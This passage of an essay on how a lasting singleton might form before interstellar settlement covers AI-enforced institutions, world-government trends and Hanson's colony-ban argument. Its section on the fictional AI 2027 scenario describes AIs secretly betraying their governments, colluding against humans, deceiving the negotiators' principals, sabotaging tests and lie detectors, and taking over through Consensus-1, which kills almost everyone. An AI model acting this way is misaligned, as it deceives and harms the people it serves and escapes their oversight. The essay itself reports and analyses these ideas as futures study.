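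*AGI and Lock-in* argues that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution run by stable AI, that institution could pursue the same agenda for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. Preserving the text of a deal is the easy part. If three copies each have an independent 1% chance of damage, the chance that most are damaged is about 3 in 10,000. With nine copies, it is about 1 in 80 million.

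Preventing the AI's goals from changing as it learns is harder. Finnveden and colleagues propose regularly resetting systems to an earlier, tested state. For an important new case, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original AI, give them the evidence in different orders and compare their verdicts. Finnveden and colleagues think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, unless it meets aliens. They make no similar claim that anyone will build one.

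The founders could at first make the institution stable for only a few decades and extend that later. A few decades would cover the 21 years before the first launch in the middle case. Finnveden and colleagues also think the institution might have to stop unauthorised travel to parts of space it doesn't yet govern, so it would probably need control over launches from the beginning.

### The deals in *AI 2027*

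*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, describes a joint successor in both of its endings. In the scenario, an American company, OpenBrain, is racing a Chinese one, DeepCent. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario as a forecast, not a recommendation. When they published it, 2027 was their most likely year for human-level AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

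In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain loses its lead because it shuts down a dangerous system and builds safer ones. By December 2027 the two companies' AIs are about equally capable, but OpenBrain has five times as much computing power. China expects to fall hopelessly behind and considers war if it can't get a mutual slowdown, much like the weaker side in the example. Diplomats discuss using spies, switching off chips, fitting chips with tamper-resistant monitors and developing AI lie detectors. They agree on nothing because neither government wants to appear to give in or is convinced that the technology would catch cheating.

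In the AI 2027 scenario, superintelligence arrives in April 2028. In July, DeepCent's AI secretly approaches OpenBrain's, admits that it doesn't care about China and offers to betray it. OpenBrain's AI gets rights to most of the resources in space, and DeepCent's gets the rest. The scenario gives no percentages, and according to a note, the AIs reach the division through something closer to a game-theoretic calculation than to ordinary negotiation. DeepCent's AI would let America overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few percent more of space.

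A public peace treaty hides this secret deal from China. The United States and China begin replacing their chips with ones that run only Consensus-1, a jointly designed AI that enforces both the treaty and the deal. Around 2030, a bloodless coup brings elections to China, and countries join a world government that the United States effectively controls. People then begin settling the solar system and preparing to go farther, but there is no date for an interstellar launch.

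In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using the dangerous system, and superintelligence arrives in December 2027. The American and Chinese AIs secretly agree to cooperate against humans. In 2029 they persuade both governments to replace them with Consensus-1, which is supposed to help both countries flourish but actually serves the two AIs. Consensus-1 combines the two AIs' goals and has no rival, so they don't need to divide space. Consensus-1 kills almost everyone in mid-2030.

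By 2035, Consensus-1 has put trillions of tons of material into orbit around the Sun. That is at least several hundred times the industrial mass needed for a slow first launch, according to the rough estimate. In a summary of *AI 2027*, the AI also launches von Neumann probes, again without a date.

In both endings, a singleton forms within about two years of superintelligence and before any interstellar launch. That would be fast enough even in the short case, where the first launch comes after about three years. The scenario is fictional, and Kokotajlo and colleagues think the events of 2027 could plausibly happen five times faster or slower. The quick deal also depends on two AIs that can bargain and design a successor without waiting for their governments to understand what they are agreeing to.

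### Cheating during the handover

The two countries in *AI 2027* replace their chips gradually to discourage cheating. If one breaks the deal after replacing 30% of its chips, it faces the replacements as well as everything the other country has. If each country started with 100 units of computing power, the cheat would have 70 units against 130.

This protection is weaker when one side is far ahead. If OpenBrain's side had 500 units and its rival had 100, OpenBrain's side could cheat at the same point and have 350 units against 250. If military strength depended only on computing power, it would keep the advantage until it had replaced 40% of its chips. The stronger side could reassure its rival by replacing its chips first, or by starting with its most important ones.

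Each country could also hide some data centres. A hidden cluster with 5% of a country's former computing power could do AI research at only about 5% of the former speed. That might not matter for a short time, but it could matter a great deal over decades. In the scenario, once Consensus-1 runs most of a country's machines, it will search for the hidden ones.

Tests are only as trustworthy as the computers that run them. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's AI designs tests to show that DeepCent's AI is misaligned. The Chinese run the tests and find nothing wrong, but DeepCent's AI may already control security in the data centres they used. Lie detectors wouldn't help much, because China wouldn't trust American ones and its own AI might sabotage Chinese ones.

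### Who the AIs speak for

In the slowdown ending, the Chinese government's superhuman negotiator works against it. In the race ending, both governments' negotiators work against them. In both endings, people approve a treaty without knowing its real terms, and the enforcement that was supposed to preserve a fair deal makes the betrayal permanent.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that a lasting institution would need to solve only an easier version of the alignment problem (getting AI to do what its makers want). The AI could be roughly as capable as a human, and its makers could use slow, expensive methods to check it, because a dominant institution can forbid more dangerous systems. Rivals who build a joint successor in the middle of a race don't yet have that power, so they would have to pause the race long enough to check the AI that is supposed to end it.

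People outside the negotiations may get nothing. The bargaining formula rewards the ability to win or to do damage, so it gives no share to a country that can do neither, whatever its population. In the slowdown ending, the Middle East, Africa and South America become irrelevant, while a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials controls the American AI.

Adding more bargainers doesn't necessarily help. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong competitors that are only a month behind. In a LessWrong discussion of the scenario, a reader describes a treaty in which Consensus-1 limits one AI to 25% of the resources in space and another to 50%, and people trade in the rest. The remaining quarter would be plenty for humanity, but people would keep it only if Consensus-1 had a reason to protect their share as well as its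 makers' shares.

### Terms that travel with the probes

A deal made on Earth would also have to hold at stars that nobody on Earth can supervise. The joint successor could put an enforcer on every probe, as in Forethought's nightwatchman proposal, but this enforcer would be bound to the terms of the deal. Both sides could inspect each probe before it left. Finnveden and colleagues expect separate expeditions to be able to keep their original values for as long as an institution at home could. If two expeditions developed different practices and later met, they could settle their differences by a procedure their founders had agreed on.

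The terms would have to be unusually complete, since nobody could get a ruling from Earth in time. They would need to cover, for example, who gets a galaxy if the probe meant for it fails, and what happens to colonies founded by probes launched before the deal. Error correction would protect the terms from damage on the way, but it would not fix mistakes in the original.

The bargain creates a singleton if the joint successor controls the weapons and can overrule both sides, even if they own separate galaxies. If the two sides divide the galaxies but keep their own forces, no singleton forms. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests that settled stars might stay easy to defend, in which case the division could last without an enforcer.

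The two sides would therefore need the joint successor most before and during settlement, when one could still seize the other's share. They might design it to dissolve once both had settled enough stars to be safe. Such a singleton would form before the first launch, but after it dissolved, nobody could ever unite the two civilisations.

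## A world government that forms over centuries

Rivals who wanted an AI to enforce a bargain would have to build it within years or decades. If nobody can launch a probe for centuries, they might instead gradually form a world government, handing it one power at a time. If industry in space doubled only once every thirty years, as national economies have in recent history, the eleven doublings before a first launch would take 330 years.

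Robin Hanson thinks a strong world government is likely to form in that time, and that it might then forbid anyone to leave.

### Why it might forbid colonies

Hanson sets out the argument in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Forager bands enforced norms on their members, farming societies did the same over larger areas, and governments today enforce many global norms through national laws. Organisations have kept growing, so Hanson expects much stronger global governance over the coming centuries. Few people want to reverse this trend. Even when a government keeps failing at something, as with the war on drugs, most would rather give it more money and power than let it stop.

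A world government might limit births, restrain competition between companies, and try to stop human values from drifting. People have reason to fear unmanaged competition. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the example of farming, which spread because farmers could feed more people and win fights over land, even though early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers. Hanson expects competitive pressures to grow in a few centuries, when artificial life starts to evolve much faster than people do.

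An independent colony could undo all these policies. Its population could grow very quickly, its values could change, and its industries could outcompete those at home. It would also lower the status of whoever ran the central government.

Hanson thinks the government would find it very hard to keep its colonies under tight control. Colonists can't wait years for permission to act, and if they take part in central decisions as equals, everyone else has to wait for them. One colony that escapes and keeps expanding can undo the government's success in controlling the others. Control also gets harder as colonies become more numerous, distant and advanced. A government that valued its rules highly might therefore ban colonies beyond some manageable distance.

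The ban would put Earth at a great disadvantage if it met aliens who had expanded freely. Hanson expects that meeting in about a billion years, which is too far away to worry most governments. He also speculates that some UFOs come from a civilisation that imposed such a ban on itself, but the argument about Earth doesn't depend on this.

If Hanson is right, a singleton forms before the first launch, and the first launch may never happen.

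### Five thousand years of larger states

Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually, partly because of the same trend from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and regional alliances. He adds that surveillance, reliable lie detection, faster communication and AI could all help, though cryptography might make central control harder. Disasters could also build support for a singleton, as the two world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations.

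The political scientist Rein Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, measured how far the trend had gone. Simply counting states would give Monaco as much weight as Russia, so Taagepera used an "effective number" of states:

N = A² ÷ (A₁² + A₂² + …)

Here A is the world's land area excluding Antarctica, and A₁, A₂ and so on are the areas of the separate states. Four states with 45%, 29%, 21% and 5% of the land have an effective number of three. Small states barely affect the result, which is useful because historians know little about most small states of the distant past.

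By this measure, the world went from perhaps a million political units 5,000 years ago to 24 in 1995. The curve that fits best is

N = 1300 × e^(−0.0019t)

where t is the year AD. The effective number halves about every 365 years and reaches one around the year 3800. The real figures stray from the curve by up to a factor of ten, so a world state could come earlier, but Taagepera thinks it highly unlikely before about 2600. If industry in space started growing in 2030 and doubled every thirty years, it would be ready for a first launch around 2360, more than 1,400 years before the curve reaches one.

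Other forecasts vary widely. The table includes three earlier ones that Taagepera cites, by Naroll, Carneiro and Marano, and one from *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, a chapter in a 2024 book on population and empires. The chapter's forecast is the year 3700 based on states' areas and 5000 based on their populations, with the caution that "projections are not predictions".

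| Forecast | Basis | Single world state |
|---|---|---|
| Naroll (1967) | Past empires, assuming some state will always be as large as the Soviet Union | Even odds by 2200 |
| Carneiro (1978) | Number of political units | About 2300 |
| Marano (1973) | Area of the largest empire | About 3500 |
| Taagepera | Effective number by area | About 3800 |
| Taagepera | Effective number by population | About 4300 |
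| *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* | Several measures combined | About 4600 |

The trend is much weaker for population than for area. Weighted by population, the effective number fell to about five around the year 100, when Han China held a large share of humanity, with no lasting fall since. Much of the later growth in area came from steppe, desert and tundra. Taagepera points out that states have now claimed nearly all such land, so the next state to set a record for area will have to take territory from other states or merge with them.

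### After the empires

In 1925, when the British Empire was at its largest, the effective number by area was nine. According to Our World in Data's *A century ago, around half of today's independent countries were European colonies*, 97 of today's independent countries were European colonies that year. Most became independent after the Second World War. The break-up of the Soviet Union then raised the effective number from 19 to 24. The United Nations' *UN Member States on the Record* lists 51 founding members in 1945 and 193 members now, although some of the later members already existed in 1945.

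This doesn't refute the long trend. Taagepera's curve gives an effective number of about 34 for 1925 and 29 for 1995, so the world was far ahead of the trend in 1925 and has since fallen back to it. But empires built over three centuries broke up within a lifetime, and the curve doesn't fall to nine until about 2620. By population, the world was well behind the trend in 1995, with an effective number of 15 where the curve gives about six.

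States used to disappear often. *States and their international relations since 1816* (Butcher and Griffiths, 2020) identifies 482 sovereign states between 1816 and 2016, so well over half must be gone. Conquest has become much rarer since 1945, a change in norms that the political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch criticises the 2024 book for leaving out. Apart from a few mergers, no large state has grown substantially since 1945, and Gleditsch thinks further splits are more likely than large expansions.

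The record also gives mixed support to Bostrom's point about technology. Taagepera links a sudden increase in the size of empires around 600 BC to better ways of governing at a distance, including Persia's relay stations for messengers. He links a later increase to the compass and the telegraph. But radio, satellites and the internet spread while empires were breaking up. Faster messages let a government rule more territory, but they also help its opponents organise. The Second World War similarly led to the United Nations but hastened the end of the European empires.

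AI could still cause another jump. The effective number never fell below 8,000 before the jump around 600 BC, and it was around 600 soon afterwards. The same proportional drop from 24 would leave about two, whereas a singleton requires one.

Counting states may be misleading, however, because countries could keep their flags and civil services while a common authority took over their most important decisions. Assadi notes that very different countries have adopted similar rules on human cloning, and cites Hanson's argument that national elites might merge into a single global one. So far, though, global institutions have little power to enforce their decisions. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with nuclear power from a country that it thinks is building a bomb, but it can't make the country stop. In Assadi's view, a body that could enforce its decisions directly would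 be a world government, and nuclear-armed states have shown no sign of accepting one.

They might change their minds for reasons nobody can foresee. Assadi imagines someone in the year 600 wondering whether one state would ever control the Middle East and North Africa. That person would probably have compared the Persian and Byzantine empires without anticipating the rise of Islam.

### Governing colonies from the centre

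If a world government could control its colonies, it would have less reason to ban them. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the philosopher Émile Torres, argues that control is feasible, at least over nearby colonies. Messages take minutes or hours to cross the solar system. Delays of years or decades between neighbouring stars would be comparable to those in ancient empires, especially if people lived much longer. On this view, only delays of millennia or more would cause the serious trouble Torres expects.

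The comparison with ancient empires understates how hard it would be to govern across interstellar distances. Persian and Chinese rulers controlled distant provinces by rotating governors and setting officials to watch one another, and they could send an army if that failed. One reader of Hanson's post imagines a governor and garrison 25 light-years from Earth. Replacements might take generations to arrive, so the reader asks why the garrison would keep obeying. Taagepera finds that large states typically stay above half their maximum size for about 130 years. At 25 light-years, a message and its reply take at least 50 years, so a government that lasted that long could complete at most two exchanges with the garrison.

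Torres makes a similar point in Nautilus by asking what use the police would be if they took three weeks to respond to a robbery. Crawford prefers a federation of planets, which would leave most decisions to the colonies. That would work for local matters such as roads and schools, but the government Hanson describes worries about births and values, which are also local.

Armstrong and Sandberg offer a more promising answer, though they were responding to Hanson's 1998 model and not to the later argument for a ban. In Hanson's model, the fastest spreaders take over only after many short hops. If each generation of colonies had a 1% chance of changing its values, a line that crossed 10,000 light-years in hops of ten light-years would have about one chance in 23,000 of keeping its original values. The direct flights that Armstrong and Sandberg propose need as few as two steps, so with the same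 1% risk per step, the chance of keeping the original values would be 98%.

They therefore expect central control to be easier and colonies to have little tendency to waste resources. A single decision-maker could even fix the probes' programming before launch.

This is a good reply to the 1998 model, but it leaves much of Hanson's later worry unanswered. A colony can also change after it lands, and it may have billions of years to do so. Sending probes directly also creates a huge number of colonies at once. If each of the 762 million galaxies within reach of the 2013 plan's fusion probes had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a rebellion, there would be about 762 rebellions. Police probes might contain them, but only if those probes stayed loyal.

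In *Our Likely Future Filter*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson calls permanently constrained expeditions "pretty unlikely" because the constraints would be so hard to maintain. He may be underestimating AI. If Finnveden and colleagues are right that AI could keep an institution's goals stable for millions of years, it could do so on a probe as well as on Earth. A government with AI that reliable would be the most able to enforce a permanent ban, but it would also need one least because it could constrain its expeditions instead.

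### A ban without end

One of Hanson's readers compares a ban on leaving to North Korea's limits on emigration. Those limits are the strictest in the world, yet by the reader's count thousands of people still get out each year. The reader asks what sort of tyranny could reduce that number to zero forever. Launching a 500-ton replicator is much harder than crossing a border river at night, so a ban could begin with fairly light inspections. But if engineers learned to build 30-gram replicators, the government would have to monitor laboratories, and perhaps private computers, permanently.

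A government with that much surveillance might be impossible to remove. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2005), argues that totalitarian states depend on finding loyal successors. While free countries exist, such a state must either let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what those leaders learn can weaken their faith in the system. Caplan therefore fears both world government and any technology that solves the succession problem. Assadi names two technologies that might solve it: AI that keeps its goals and treatments that stop leaders from ageing.

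The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by a world government couldn't escape by moving to another country. They could escape only to another star, and a launch ban would prevent that.

The reply to Torres objects more broadly that if diversity is dangerous enough to justify keeping people out of space, it is dangerous on Earth too, where enemies can reach each other more easily. A government that accepted this reasoning would have to suppress diversity at home, which the reply calls repugnant. This objection applies fully to Hanson's government, which wants to stop values from drifting anywhere, but it is weaker against a government that fears only weapons launched from other stars.

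Hanson doesn't like this outcome either. Overcoming Bias' *Will World Government Rot?* suggests that global governance could make the whole world system decay, as many other systems do with age. Another Overcoming Bias post says a world government would face no outside threats and could therefore survive even if it did harm. A participant in the forum discussion *We shouldn't colonize mars until we have a world government* instead expects a union without rivals to dissolve eventually, because its members have less reason to cooperate and more reason to grab what they can. That would end the ban, and the successor states might well race to launch.

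A permanent ban would give up every galaxy that probes could settle, but a ban that eventually ended would give up only a small share of them. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures imply a loss of about one galaxy a year, so a million-year ban would put about a million galaxies out of reach, or about 0.02% of those that the fastest probes could otherwise settle.

It would also leave everyone around one star. The reply to Torres cites a traditional estimate that the chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity is about one in 100 million per year. Hanson estimates that Earth can support advanced life for another half a billion years, and at that rate the chance of extinction over the whole period is more than 99%. A government that allowed settlement within the solar system could remove most of this danger by deflecting asteroids and keeping people on several worlds. It would have much less protection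 against a passing neutron star or black hole, which the reply also mentions, but such an encounter is far less likely.
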